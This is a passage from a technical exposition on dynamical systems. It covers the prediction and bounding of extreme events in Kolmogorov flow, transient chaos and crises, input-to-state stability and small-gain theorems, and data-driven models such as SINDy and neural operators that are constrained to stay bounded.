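The mean of A is therefore at most 2.5 and the mean of D at most 1.25. The steady solution reaches these bounds, so no bound that holds for every trajectory can be lower. But 1.25 is more than six times the threshold for an extreme event, so D can cross that threshold repeatedly without violating either bound.

### How a burst starts

Each burst in D comes shortly after a burst in I, so Farazmand and Sapsis looked for what makes I grow. I depends on the strength of the sin(4y) wave, which they call the mean flow, and on how well this wave lines up with the force. The wave is always close to perfect alignment and seems to drift away from it during bursts, so alignment does not cause the growth. The mean flow must therefore gain energy from other waves. The nonlinear term in the Navier–Stokes equations transfers energy within groups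 of three waves, called triads, and a chaotic flow contains too many triads to check one by one.

To find the right triad, they solved an optimisation problem:

maximise dI/dt over all incompressible velocity fields u, subject to D(u) = 0.117

Apart from a constant, dI/dt is the average over the square of

4u₁u₂ cos(4y) − 16νu₁ sin(4y)

where u₁ and u₂ are the velocities along x and y. The constraint on D keeps the search close to states that the flow actually visits. Without it, the product u₁u₂ could make the growth rate as large as we like.

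Numerical searches from random starting guesses found only one solution besides two simple multiples of the force. Three waves dominate this solution: (1,0), (0,4) and (1,4), where (a, b) is a wave with a periods across the square in x and b in y. They form a triad because (1,0) + (0,4) = (1,4). The (1,0) wave is about ten times as strong as any other.

This solution appears to be the global maximum, but Farazmand and Sapsis did not prove it. Fast growth at one instant may also die out before it produces a burst. Simulations provide better evidence. In them, the (1,0) wave weakens sharply at almost the same time as I bursts. The wave passes energy to the mean flow, the stronger mean flow draws more power from the force, and dissipation then rises. The trigger for this transfer remained unknown, and a model with only these three waves behaves too differently from the full flow to identify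 it.

### Warnings and their errors

Farazmand and Sapsis therefore used the strength m of the (1,0) wave to predict whether D would exceed 0.194 between 1 and 2 time units later. D almost never did so when m was above 0.5, and almost always did when m was below 0.3. The chance was 50% when m was about 0.4, which they chose as the warning threshold.

In a test on 100,000 states, the alarm detected 95.6% of the cases in which an extreme event followed. Missed events made up 0.26% of all predictions and false alarms 0.85%, so about one alarm in eight was false. The states were only 0.1 time units apart, so these are percentages of moments rather than of separate bursts.

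A lead time of 1 is about 2.2 eddy turnover times (the natural time scale of the swirling motion). Dissipation takes about one turnover time to rise from one standard deviation above its mean to two, so the warning usually comes before this rise. Doubling the lead time lowers the detection rate to 82%. At a lead time of 1, the rate falls to 88.4% at Re = 60, 81.2% at Re = 80 and 72.3% at Re = 100. Those three tests used a lower threshold of one standard deviation above the mean, so their detection rates are not strictly comparable with the result at Re = 40.

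Katsidoniotaki and Sapsis (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Deep Learning for Predicting Extreme Events*, obtained earlier warnings by tracking a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors have grown over the last 5 time units. A neural network learns the dynamics from recorded velocity fields, without the equations, and the method then follows the six directions in which errors grow fastest. Following only two directions underestimates the growth, while following eight gives almost the same result as six. Longer windows of 10 or 20 time units blur the signal.

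A second network uses the recent history of this exponent to forecast D. On data not used in training, it beat a forecast based on the (1,0) wave at every lead time tested, from 2 to 15. Its accuracy stayed high up to a lead time of about 10, or 22 turnover times, and had dropped noticeably by 15.

Zolman, Mokbel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections*, confirmed the role of the same waves with a different method. They calculated how strongly dissipation over the next 4 time units depends on each feature of the present flow. The four most important patterns resemble sin x, cos x, sin 4y and cos 4y, which are the (1,0) and (0,4) waves, although the method does not assume that the patterns are waves. In a plot of the first two coordinates, ordinary states formed a ring, and the flow moved inside the ring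 during bursts. These two coordinates were enough to detect most events up to about 8 time units ahead.

They also added a controller that pushes the two coordinates back towards the ring, and it prevents every extreme event in the run they show. That is good evidence for the mechanism, but a single run does not prove that the controller works from every starting state. The controller also works only if someone can apply a force of the right shape throughout the fluid.

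In other systems, the quantity to monitor is less obvious. Zolman and colleagues applied the method to 101 coupled oscillators, a model of networks such as groups of neurons, which occasionally all fire together. The calculation singled out oscillator 23. Earlier work had found that large events become much more likely once 23 oscillators are active. A classifier based on two coordinates detected 87% of the events in advance.

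A variable can also stay small long after a burst has become inevitable. The 2016 paper by Farazmand and Sapsis includes a three-variable system in which z stays close to zero until about time 950 and then shoots up. The instability becomes dominant at about time 550, when the trajectory nears an equilibrium where z grows at the rate 0.1. But z is so small by then that it must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁷ to be visible on a graph. An indicator based on the growth of small errors turns positive at time 550, some 400 time units before the burst.

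### Limits from a known starting state

Even a good warning misses some events. A proof can cover them all, and it can give a much lower limit if it only has to cover trajectories from a known set of starting states. Fantuzzi and Goluskin (2020), in *Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization*, look for an auxiliary function V(t, x) such that

∂V/∂t + f·∇V ≤ 0

Φ ≤ V

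at every time and state that these trajectories might reach. The first inequality prevents V from increasing along a trajectory, so Φ at any later time is at most the starting value of V. The largest value of V on the starting set is therefore an upper bound on Φ. Unlike the bounds on extremes over a whole attractor, this one can be lower than the value of Φ at an unstable equilibrium, if no trajectory from the starting set goes there.

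In one example with two variables, every trajectory tends to the origin, but x₁ can grow first. Starting from (0, 1), the true maximum of x₁ is about 0.300564. The function V = (1 + x₁² + x₂²)/2 gives a bound of 1, and no quadratic V does better. Polynomials of degree four lower the bound to 0.414, and those of degree six lower it to 0.300569. At degree eight, the bound agrees with the true maximum to eight decimal places. For a whole circle of starting states, the bound falls from 1.75 at degree two to 0.493137 at degree ten, which matches the true maximum.

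For ordinary differential equations, suitable V give bounds as close to the true maximum as we like if the time span is finite, the trajectories stay in a bounded region and the equations are regular enough. Over an infinite time this can fail. Take x' = x² − x³ and Φ = 4x(1 − x), with starting states between −1 and 0. From these states x never becomes positive, so Φ never exceeds 0. But a trajectory that starts just above 0 passes x = 1/2, where Φ = 1, on its way to 1. If the inequalities must hold on the whole interval from −1 to 1, V must therefore be at least 1 just above 0, and by continuity also at 0, so every bound is at least 1. If they must hold only between −1 and 0, V = 0 gives the exact maximum, 0.

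For Kolmogorov flow, the inequality D' ≤ 0.5 − D/40 gives a bound of this type. If the dissipation D starts at its average of 0.117, it is guaranteed to stay below 0.194 for about 0.15 time units, a third of a turnover time. The inequality is crude because it allows for the velocity field that makes D grow fastest at a given D. A better V should extend the guarantee, but finding one is hard. Fantuzzi and Goluskin's largest computed example has 16 variables, while the simulations at Re = 40 used a 128 × 128 grid.

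### Limits on the fraction of time

A bound on an average also limits how often large values occur. Suppose that Φ is never negative and its long-run average is at most U. If Φ is above kU for a fraction p of the time, those periods alone contribute at least pkU to the average. So pkU ≤ U, and

fraction of time above kU ≤ 1/k

This bound is Markov's inequality. It needs no further information about the dynamics, but it is weak for rare events. In Kolmogorov flow, the measured mean of the dissipation D is 0.117 and the threshold for an extreme event is 0.194, so k = 1.66 and the inequality allows extreme dissipation up to 60% of the time. In the test of the warning signal, only 5.9% of the states were followed by an extreme event 1 to 2 time units later, so D is above the threshold at most about 5.9% of the time.

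The mean of 0.117 is measured, while the proven upper bound on the mean is 1.25. Because that bound is above the threshold of 0.194, the inequality does not limit how often D exceeds the threshold. It does imply that D is above 12.5 at most 10% of the time.

The inequality cannot be improved if we know only the average, because Φ could equal kU for a fraction 1/k of the time and be zero otherwise. If we also know the standard deviation, we can use the fact that Φ is two or more standard deviations above its mean at most 20% of the time.

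Bounds on averages of higher powers can also limit how often extreme values occur. In the Lorenz system, the mean of z is at most 27, so z can be above 45 for at most 60% of the time. The numerical bound of 592,827 on the mean of z⁴ lowers this limit to 592,827/45⁴, or 14%.

All these limits concern the long run, so a quantity that may exceed its threshold 1% of the time could do so for about 14 minutes every day or for one whole year in a century.

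### When the confinement itself fails

So far the confining region has stayed in place. It can also disappear if the equations change slightly. A simple example is the logistic map, which updates a number x in steps:

new x = cx(1 − x)

The logistic map, which sends x to cx(1 − x), has a maximum value of c/4, at x = 1/2. For c from 0 to 4, a state between 0 and 1 therefore stays in that range, and at c = 4 its motion is chaotic. Above c = 4, some states near 1/2 jump past 1, become negative at the next step and then diverge to minus infinity.

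Celso Grebogi, Edward Ott and James Yorke named such sudden changes *crises* in 1982. A crisis typically happens when a chaotic attractor touches an unstable periodic orbit or the edge of the set of states that it attracts. If c = 4 + δ, the gap around x = 1/2 through which states escape is about √δ/2 wide. A typical trajectory lands in this gap with probability √δ/π at each step, so it escapes after about π/√δ steps on average, which is about 3,100 steps for δ = 10⁻⁶ and 314,000 for δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

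Until it escapes, the motion looks just like permanent chaos, so it is called *transient chaos*. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a test run of 1,000 steps has about a 73% chance of ending without an escape. The chance of escape at the next step is roughly the same however long the system has already run, so a long record of safe operation does not make escape less likely. If c drifts slowly past 4, the motion may not visibly change, so the loss of the guarantee can be detected only by checking whether c/4 ≤ 1 still holds.

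Other crises enlarge an attractor without letting the state escape. Just below c = 3.857, the chaotic states of the logistic map lie in three narrow bands. Just above that value, the state still spends most of its time in those bands but occasionally bursts out over a much wider interval. The bound 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 holds both before and after the change, so it can't be used to predict it.

The Lorenz system can lose its chaotic attractor while keeping its global bound. If r falls from 28 to below about 24.06, chaos becomes transient. Trajectories may loop around the two outer equilibria for a long time, but almost all eventually spiral into one of them. James and Ellen Yorke found in 1979 that the average duration of this transient chaos grows without limit as r approaches 24.06 from below. The absorbing ball, which at r = 22 has a radius of about 33 and is centred at z = 32, contains both the chaotic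 phase and the steady state that follows. Its existence therefore doesn't guarantee that the flow keeps moving.

Noise can also push a state out of a region that would otherwise hold it. Farazmand and Sapsis describe rare jumps between two long-lived states, neither of which need be extreme. The equation x' = x − x³ has such states at 1 and −1. Now add random pushes whose accumulated effect has variance 2s per unit of time. For small s, Kramers' formula gives the average wait before a jump as about

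π√2 · e^(1/(4s))

For s = 0.05 the wait is about 660 time units, and for s = 0.02 it is about 1.2 million. In the frictionless Hénon–Heiles well, by contrast, reducing the noise a hundredfold only tripled the average escape time. The wait grows much faster here as s falls because the system keeps pulling the state back to 1, and an escape requires an unusual run of pushes in the same direction.

A global bound survives these jumps. Applying the auxiliary function x²/2 and including the average effect of the noise gives

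mean of x⁴ = mean of x² + s

Since the mean of x⁴ is at least the square of the mean of x², the mean of x² is at most (1 + √(1 + 4s))/2. For s = 0.05, this bound is about 1.05, however often the state jumps.

The jumps depend on noise that has no maximum size. The pull back towards 1 is strongest at x = 0.577, where it equals 0.385. If the total push is always smaller than 0.385, a trajectory that starts to the right of that point can never cross it.

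## What happens to a bound when the model is wrong

The inequalities in the earlier sections apply to the equations as written, which never describe a real system exactly. A bound can still hold despite some error in the model. Let the error d be the true velocity minus the model's velocity at the same state. The real system is then the model plus a disturbance d, so a bound that holds for every disturbance up to a certain size also holds for every model error up to that size, including errors that nobody has identified.

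### Input-to-state stability

A system that settles by itself might seem sure to stay bounded under a bounded push. Linear systems do, but Dashkovskiy, Efimov and Sontag (2011), in *Input to State Stability and Allied System Properties*, give a nonlinear system that does not:

x' = −3x + (1 + 2x²)u

With u = 0, every state decays to zero. With u = 1, the solution from x = 2 reaches infinity at time 0.41. A smaller positive u only raises the threshold above which solutions escape. With u = 0.001, states above about 1,500 still escape to infinity.

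Eduardo Sontag introduced a property in 1989 that excludes this. A system is *input-to-state stable* if, for every starting state and every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D)

where D is the largest size the disturbance reaches. Control theorists call β and γ comparison functions. The function γ, also called the gain, is zero when D is zero and increases continuously with D. The function β increases with the distance of the starting state and falls to zero as time passes. So the effect of the start fades, while the allowance for the disturbance stays. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, explains why γ may be a curve: a good notion of stability should survive a nonlinear change of variables, and such a change bends straight lines.

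Sontag and Wang proved in 1995 that a Lyapunov function can always certify this property. As Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, states the theorem, a system with smooth enough equations and an equilibrium at zero is input-to-state stable exactly when some smooth V, which is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit away from it, satisfies

V' ≤ −a(|x|) + b(|d|)

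Here a and b are increasing functions that equal zero at zero, and a must be unbounded so that it outweighs any given disturbance when the state is large enough. For x' = −x³ + d, take V = x²/2. Then V' = −x⁴ + xd, which is negative whenever |x|³ > |d|. The state therefore ends up no farther from zero than about the cube root of the largest disturbance, so a disturbance eight times as large only doubles the limit.

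A finite-dimensional system that is stable without disturbances always tolerates small enough disturbances near its equilibrium. *Characterizations of integral input-to-state stability for bilinear systems in infinite dimensions* (2014) points out that this fails for infinite-dimensional systems, where arbitrarily small disturbances can produce unbounded trajectories. A partial differential equation therefore needs an estimate that includes the disturbance. The energy bound for two-dimensional fluids already includes it, since an error of size δ in the force adds at most δ/(νλ₁) to the radius. For the square metre of water, an error of 0.0001 m/s² adds at most 2.5 m/s.

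### The Lorenz ball with an error in the equations

The Lorenz system never settles at one point, so the distance from the ball's centre stays positive even when d = 0. The definition of input-to-state stability therefore needs an extra constant on the right-hand side, and control theorists call the resulting property input-to-state *practical* stability.

Let R be the distance from (0, 0, 38). For the exact equations, V = R² satisfies V' ≤ −2V + 2K with K about 1,540. An error of size at most δ does the most harm when it points straight outward, where it adds 2δR to V'. Dividing by 2R gives

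R' ≤ −R + K/R + δ

The distance falls whenever R exceeds the positive root of

R² − δR − K = 0

This root is 39.2 for δ = 0, 39.7 for δ = 1 and 44.6 for δ = 10. At every earlier time, the distance is at most e^(−t) times its starting value, plus δ, plus 39.25. This bound fits the definition above, with γ(δ) = δ and an extra constant of 39.25.

A forecast made with the wrong equations does much worse. Even from a perfectly measured start, the gap between forecast and truth grows roughly like

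(δ/λ)(e^(λt) − 1), with λ = 0.906

The forecast error reaches 10 units after about 2.5 time units, or three to four loops, for δ = 1, and after about 0.7 time units for δ = 10. Although a model error of δ = 1 ruins the forecast this quickly, it adds only 1.3% to the radius of the ball. For the forecast to stay useful for 18 time units, the equations would have to be accurate to about a millionth of a unit of velocity.

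The ball is much larger than the attractor, so this calculation does not show that the disturbed motion stays near the attractor. Schmid, Kapustyan and Dashkovskiy (2019), in *Asymptotic gain results for attractors of semilinear systems*, prove that for a class of reaction–diffusion equations the disturbed solution ends up within γ(D) of the undisturbed global attractor, where γ(D) goes to zero with D. Their proof gives no formula for γ, and such a function can be very steep. In Zelik's equation with ε = −0.0001, the attractor is the single point 0, yet a constant push of 0.0001 can hold a state at y = 1.

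### Errors that grow with distance

So far δ has been the same everywhere. Suppose instead that the error may be as large as κR, so that it grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. Then

V' ≤ −2(1 − κ)V + 2K

and the limiting radius is √(K/(1 − κ)). It is 55.5 for κ = 1/2 and 124 for κ = 0.9. At κ = 1 the error can cancel the whole decay rate, and the inequality no longer limits V.

Above κ = 1 this certificate proves nothing, but the true system may still be bounded. Escape is certain for some larger errors. If the error is exactly 3 times the vector from the centre to the state, then on the z-axis

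z' = z/3 − 114

and every state on the axis except z = 342 runs off to infinity. The same happens for any multiple above 8/3. For multiples between 1 and 8/3, this ball leaves the question open.

If the form of a model error is known, it can be possible to find a bound even when the error's size alone is not enough to give one. Suppose the true r is 29 and the model uses 28. The missing term is x in the second equation, which can be as large as R, so κ = 1 and the general estimate gives no radius. Repeating the hand calculation with r = 29 gives a ball of radius 40.3. It is therefore better to keep an uncertain coefficient in the algebra than to treat it as an error known only by its size.

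Errors that grow faster than the distance are worse, and measurements can easily miss them. Add 0.001z² to the third Lorenz equation. On the original attractor z stays below about 48.4, by Goluskin's numerical bound, and there the new term is less than 2% of the damping term βz. Data from normal operation would barely reveal it. But on the z-axis the equation is now

z' = −8z/3 + 0.001z²

so a state that starts above z ≈ 2,667 reaches infinity in finite time. The Lorenz system with this term has no absorbing set at all.

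The model still has a local guarantee, for trajectories that start close enough to the centre. In the ball of radius 45 around the same centre, z is at most 83, so the new term is at most 6.9. On the surface of that ball, the distance from the centre therefore changes at a rate of at most −45 + 34.2 + 6.9, which is negative. The same calculation gives a negative rate at every distance from 45 to 900, so every trajectory that starts within 900 units of the centre still ends up in the ball of radius 45. If nobody has tested a model beyond some region, a local guarantee is the appropriate claim. It requires the inward inequality to hold everywhere on the region's boundary, with the largest error allowed anywhere on it. A small average error over the data is not enough, because a trajectory can leave through a single place where the error is large.

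### Disturbances with a limited total

Some disturbances are violent but brief. *Integral input-to-state stability* measures the accumulated disturbance in place of its largest value:

α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ∫γ(|d(s)|) ds

The integral runs from time 0 to t, and α is another comparison function, this one unbounded. The corresponding Lyapunov inequality has the same form as before, but the function a only has to be positive away from the equilibrium and may level off or shrink far from it.

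The system x' = −x + xd has this weaker property. Its solution is

x(t) = x(0) exp(−t + ∫d(s) ds)

In the system x' = −x + xd, a constant disturbance of d = 2 makes x grow like e^t. But if the integral of |d| never exceeds 3, |x| is at most about 20|x(0)|e^(−t), however high the individual peaks of d are. In Sontag's example x' = −arctan x + d, a constant disturbance of 2 also makes x grow without bound, but for a different reason. The restoring term never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, in size, so it is too weak to offset the disturbance at any value of x.

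Sontag also describes a robot arm that can turn and extend, with a standard controller that pulls it towards a target position. The arm settles if the target is fixed, but certain targets that keep moving within a bounded range cause a nonlinear resonance, and the motion grows without limit. The arm is still integral input-to-state stable, so disturbances whose total over time is small enough have a limited effect.

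This describes a gust or a collision well, but a model error usually lasts as long as the system runs, so its total and the bound both grow without limit. Some systems also satisfy the stronger bound when the input stays below what *Interpreting models of infectious diseases in terms of integral input-to-state stability* (2020) defines as an *input threshold*. In x' = −x + xd, any threshold below 1 works. For example, if |d| never exceeds 0.9, x decays at a rate of at least 0.1.

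### Bounds on parts and a bound on the whole

Engineers often model a large system part by part, and each part disturbs the others. Stability of the separate parts is not enough. Mironchenko gives the pair

x₁' = −x₁ + x₂x₁²

x₂' = −x₂

Each part settles when the other is at zero, and x₂ does not depend on x₁. But the product p = x₁x₂ obeys p' = p(p − 2), so x₁ becomes infinite in finite time whenever p starts above 2. The first part is not input-to-state stable with x₂ as its disturbance. A chain in which each part affects only later ones is input-to-state stable if every part is.

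Feedback needs a further condition. Take two parts that both start at zero:

x₁' = −x₁ + x₂/2 + 1

x₂' = −x₂ + gx₁ + 2

Let X₁ and X₂ be the largest sizes of x₁ and x₂ up to some time. Each part has a decay rate of 1, so its size cannot exceed the largest push on it:

X₁ ≤ X₂/2 + 1, X₂ ≤ gX₁ + 2

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives (1 − g/2)X₁ ≤ 2. The product g/2 is the *loop gain*, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance.

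| g | Loop gain | Limit on x₁ | Limit on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 10 | 18 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 40 | 78 |
| 2 | 1 | none | none |

The solutions approach these limits, so the bounds are exact. At g = 2 the sum 2x₁ + x₂ increases forever at a constant rate of 4.

The *small-gain theorem* generalizes this. Two input-to-state stable parts with constant gains form an input-to-state stable whole if the loop gain is below one. In 1994, Jiang, Teel and Praly proved a version for gains that vary with amplitude. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extended it to any finite number of parts. With constant gains, its condition is that every eigenvalue of the gain matrix has absolute value below one.

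When the gains vary, a loop gain below one at every amplitude is still not enough. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth show this with two identical parts,

x₁' = −x₁ + x₂(1 − e^(−x₂)) + u

x₂' = −x₂ + x₁(1 − e^(−x₁)) + u

The loop gain is below one for every positive amplitude but approaches one as the amplitude grows. A constant input of u = 0.00045 creates an equilibrium at x₁ = x₂ = 10, and if both states start at the same value above 10, they grow without bound. With u = 0.00000004, that threshold is about 20. The theorem therefore requires a margin that keeps growing with amplitude.

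*Small gain theorems for general networks of heterogeneous infinite-dimensional systems* (2019) shows that whenever a set of gains violates the basic small-gain condition, some network of input-to-state stable parts with those gains is unstable, so a much weaker condition on the gains alone could not guarantee stability. A particular network that violates the condition may still be stable. In x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂, x₂' = −x₂ − 2x₁, the loop gain is 4, yet x₁² + x₂² decays like e^(−2t) because the two coupling terms cancel. A gain measures the size of an influence but not its sign, so the cancellation on which the absorbing ball depends would not show up in a small-gain test that treated the three Lorenz equations as separate parts. *Example Demonstrating the Application of Small-gain and Density Propagation Conditions for Interconnections* (2016) treats two parts whose loop gain is too large over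 some ranges of amplitude, and uses an extra condition on those ranges to prove that almost every trajectory still converges.

### Missing states and delays

A model may leave out a variable, such as the bending of a robot arm or the temperature of a motor. The model's error then depends on the past as well as the present visible state, so repeated tests at the same visible state can give different results.

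The small-gain argument covers this case if the hidden part is stable. If the hidden part's effect on the Lorenz equations is, in the long run, at most half the largest recent distance from the centre, the limiting radius is again 55.5, even though the error lags behind the state. If the hidden part is unstable, no amount of damping in the visible equations helps, and a short test can miss the instability while the hidden variable is still small.

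Delays turn damping into driving. The model x' = −x predicts steady decay. If the restoring force really responds to the state a time τ ago, the equation is

x'(t) = −x(t − τ)

and for τ = π/2, or about 1.57, x = cos t is an exact solution that never decays. Longer delays make the oscillation grow. The model's error here is x(t) − x(t − τ), which is at most τ times the largest recent speed, and that speed is at most the largest |x| a little earlier. The loop gain is therefore at most τ, so the small-gain argument guarantees decay for τ below 1, about two-thirds of the true limit.

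A digital controller creates a similar error every time it acts on an old measurement. Mironchenko describes a rule that Tabuada published in 2007, under which the controller measures again when the error reaches a set fraction of what the Lyapunov inequality can absorb. Consider x' = x + u, where the controller sets u to −2 times the last measured x. If e is the measured value minus the present one, then

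x' = −x − 2e

and x keeps shrinking as long as |e| stays below |x|/2. A controller that measures again when |e| reaches 0.4|x| must do so about every 0.25 time units. Tabuada's theorem guarantees, under mild smoothness conditions, that for any bounded set of starting states the time between measurements never falls below some positive minimum.

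## Learned models with boundedness built in

When the equations are unknown or too slow to solve, researchers fit a model to recorded data. For a chaotic system, such a model can predict the next few steps well and still fail in a long run, where each prediction becomes the input for the next. Some runs grow without limit, and others settle into a steady state that the real system never reaches.

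The cause is usually the training data, which come almost entirely from states near the attractor. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems* (Li, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues, 2021) points out that nothing then guarantees how the model behaves elsewhere. *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity* (Tang, Sapsis and Azizan, 2024) cites models that blew up after reaching a state absent from their training data. A run that blows up can't be used to estimate long-run averages, which are the main thing we can hope to predict this far ahead.

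### Fitting equations that have a trapping ball

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) fits explicit equations to data. It estimates each variable's rate of change, then writes that rate as a combination of as few candidate terms as possible. With three variables, the constant, linear and quadratic terms give 10 candidates per equation, or 30 coefficients in all.

Requiring the quadratic terms to preserve energy imposes ten linear conditions on the coefficients, which leaves 20 free. Schlegel and Noack's two-variable example, run backwards in time, shows that energy preservation alone does not guarantee boundedness. The fit must also have a centre m for which A_s(m) is negative definite.

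In *Promoting global stability in data-driven models of quadratic nonlinear dynamics* (2021), Kaptanoglu, Callaham and colleagues therefore searched for the model's coefficients and the centre m of the trapping ball together. Directly requiring A_s(m) to be negative definite tended to ruin the fit, so they kept a second matrix that is always negative definite and penalised its distance from A_s(m). The penalty encourages a trapping ball but doesn't guarantee one, so the finished model still needs checking.

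They tried this on noisy Lorenz data, starting the fitted models from new random states. Most unconstrained models diverged. Models with energy-preserving quadratic terms mostly stayed bounded, but many wrongly decayed to a fixed point. The models fitted with the penalty followed the correct attractor. They showed this with plotted trajectories and did not compare long-run averages. For a nine-variable model of the flow behind a cylinder, Kaptanoglu and colleagues could not get an accurate fit that passed the test. All of their simulations from many random starts stayed bounded, but there is no proof that the model is bounded.

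Heide, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven nonlinear aerodynamics models with certifiably optimal boundedness properties*, make the condition strict by alternating between two convex problems. They fix the centre and fit the coefficients while keeping the largest eigenvalue of A_s(m) below a set level, then fix the coefficients and move the centre to minimise that eigenvalue. They discard any model for which the eigenvalue is not negative at the end, and choose among the rest by prediction error, number of terms and trapping radius. This also discards some bounded models, because bounded systems such as the three-variable counterexample of Liao and colleagues can fail the test.

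The method recovered σ = 9.9903, r = 27.9684 and β = 2.6661 from 5,000 steps of one Lorenz trajectory. The fitted model's trapping radius is 39.31, against 39.25 for the true equations. For a nine-variable shear flow with irregular bursts, the fitted and true radii agree to within 0.001%. Both tests favour the method because the data came from equations of exactly the form being fitted.

Heide and colleagues modeled a harder case, airflow over a wing section, using six flow patterns that capture 80% of the energy of the fluctuations. They fitted the equations to 400 snapshots spanning 0.8 time units. The model reproduces the size of the flow's regular oscillation but slowly drifts out of phase. In tests on flows disturbed by a pulse, it stayed well inside its trapping ball of radius 1,457. Those tests lasted about 1.9 time units, so the model's accuracy has been checked only over a short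 period, although it is proven to stay bounded for all time.

Noise and open boundaries can leave quadratic terms that preserve energy only approximately. Peng, Kaptanoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Local stability guarantees for data-driven quadratically nonlinear models*, derived a local guarantee for this case. If R is the distance from the centre, then

R' ≤ ‖d‖ − |λ₁|R + (ε/3)R²

where ε measures how far the quadratic terms are from preserving energy. If ε is small enough, the right-hand side is negative between two radii:

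R = (3|λ₁|/2ε)(1 ± √(1 − 4ε‖d‖/(3λ₁²)))

Every trajectory that starts inside the outer radius ends up near or inside the inner one. For the Lorenz equations with 0.001z² added to the third equation and distances measured from (0, 0, 38), ‖d‖ = 99.9, |λ₁| = 1 and ε = 0.003, so the radii are 113 and 887. The hand calculation for the same system gave 45 and 900, so the general formula's bound is slightly weaker for the outer radius and much weaker for the inner one.

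Peng and colleagues fitted 20 models to Lorenz data with different draws of noise. At 25% noise, plain SINDy gave no provably bounded models, energy preservation alone gave 10, and the new method gave 17 with a local guarantee. At 50% noise, the counts were 0, 0 and 10.

### Networks that must lose energy at large amplitude

A neural operator is a network that takes a whole field, such as the velocity of a fluid, and returns the field a short time later. Li and colleagues used two safeguards to keep its predictions bounded. They trained the network to shrink random states drawn from a shell well outside the attractor. For states beyond the shell, they modified the network's output with a fixed rule that shrinks the state. Only the fixed rule can give a proof of boundedness, since a network that shrinks every sampled state may still enlarge an unsampled one.

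The model's behaviour far from the attractor is then chosen rather than learned, and it can be wrong. For example, on the line x = y, z = 0 of the true Lorenz system, the distance from the origin increases however far out the state is. A model that moves such states towards the origin misrepresents the approach to the attractor, but this need not affect long-run averages if its trajectories stay away from the shell afterwards.

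The test case was Kolmogorov flow, a fluid on a periodic domain driven in alternating bands. When started near the attractor, the network trained without the shell blew up, while the one trained with it returned to the attractor. The training loss also penalised errors in the field's derivatives, because networks trained on mean square error alone often missed fine detail that affects quantities such as dissipation.

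This method requires someone to decide in advance where the shrinking should start. Tang and colleagues instead trained a network to learn an energy function V together with the dynamics. A final layer corrects the predicted velocity so that V falls wherever it is above a level c. They tested their method on Lorenz 96, a ring of coupled variables that loosely imitates weather, and on a truncated Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

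Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, extended this to neural operators that step forward in time. Here V is a weighted squared distance from a learned centre. At each step, the network makes a raw prediction, and the final layer compares its V with the limit

0.99 × max(V of the present state, c)

If V at the raw prediction exceeds the limit, the layer moves the prediction to a state where V equals the limit. Outside the ellipsoid V ≤ c, V therefore falls by at least 1% per step. Training requires replacing this abrupt switch with a smooth one. This loosens the limit slightly, but the proof still guarantees a fall of about 0.13% per step. A penalty on the ellipsoid's volume keeps it from becoming too large to be useful.

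Goertzen and colleagues ran the network with and without this layer for 2,000 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and 10,000 steps on Kolmogorov flow. All three measures in the table compare a run's statistics with those of the true system, and lower is better. The first two are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two distributions are identical.

| System | Measure | Without the layer | With the layer |
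|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Distribution of values at grid points | 0.627 | 0.021 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Distribution over the two main patterns | 11.88 | 1.27 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Difference in energy spectrum | 33.14 | 0.019 |
| Kolmogorov flow | Distribution of values at grid points | 0.141 | 0.062 |
| Kolmogorov flow | Distribution over the two main patterns | 5.30 | 0.99 |
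| Kolmogorov flow | Difference in energy spectrum | 11.79 | 0.37 |

These gains are large, but the network without the layer blew up on the first system and drifted to large values on the second. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the layer would improve a network that stays bounded without it. Clipping every grid value to a fixed range would also guarantee boundedness, so a clipped network would be a fairer baseline.

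### Conserving totals exactly

Weather and climate emulators, networks trained to imitate the atmosphere, can fail more slowly. Suppose an emulator steps forward six hours at a time and wrongly adds 0.001% to the atmosphere's mass at each step. The error would not be noticeable in any single forecast, but the mass would grow by 1.5% in a year and 16% in ten.

The remedy is to correct the prediction after each step. For dry air, the software adds up the predicted mass and multiplies every grid value by the same factor to restore the previous total. For water, the required total is the previous one plus evaporation minus precipitation. For energy, it is the previous total plus the net heat and radiation that entered through the top and bottom of the atmosphere. Goertzen and colleagues note that existing network layers can enforce linear equalities of this kind exactly. A uniform correction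 fixes the total regardless of where the error arose, so it may alter regions that the network had predicted correctly.

Exact conservation gives a bound only in some cases. If no grid cell can hold a negative amount of air, a fixed total limits the amount in every cell, but it does not limit the wind speed. An energy budget could limit the wind, but only if the energy supply is also controlled. A conservation rule makes the totals match the flows in and out, but those flows can still be wrong. If an emulator's atmosphere absorbs one watt per square metre too much and nothing offsets it, the air warms by about 3°C a year even though the energy accounting is exact.

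### Bounded but with the wrong attractor

A learned model can stay bounded and still be inaccurate. One of the models that Peng and colleagues fitted to Lorenz data with 50% noise stays bounded and chaotic in simulation, but it moves on a different strange attractor. Its boundedness has only been observed in simulation, because A_s(m) has a positive eigenvalue and the method finds no region that it can certify.

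Proving that a model is bounded does not guarantee that its attractor is right. The theorem behind *ECO* holds for any network, trained or not. If the network always returned the same field, chosen well inside the ellipsoid, every run would be provably bounded but would settle into the same steady state.

Conversely, the Lorenz equations with the extra 0.001z² term can produce realistic chaos without being bounded. Researchers therefore have to test the attractor separately, by comparing long-run distributions and spectra with data not used for training.

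### From the fitted model to the real system

A trapping ball computed from a fitted model confines the real system only if the model's inward speed exceeds its error everywhere on the boundary.

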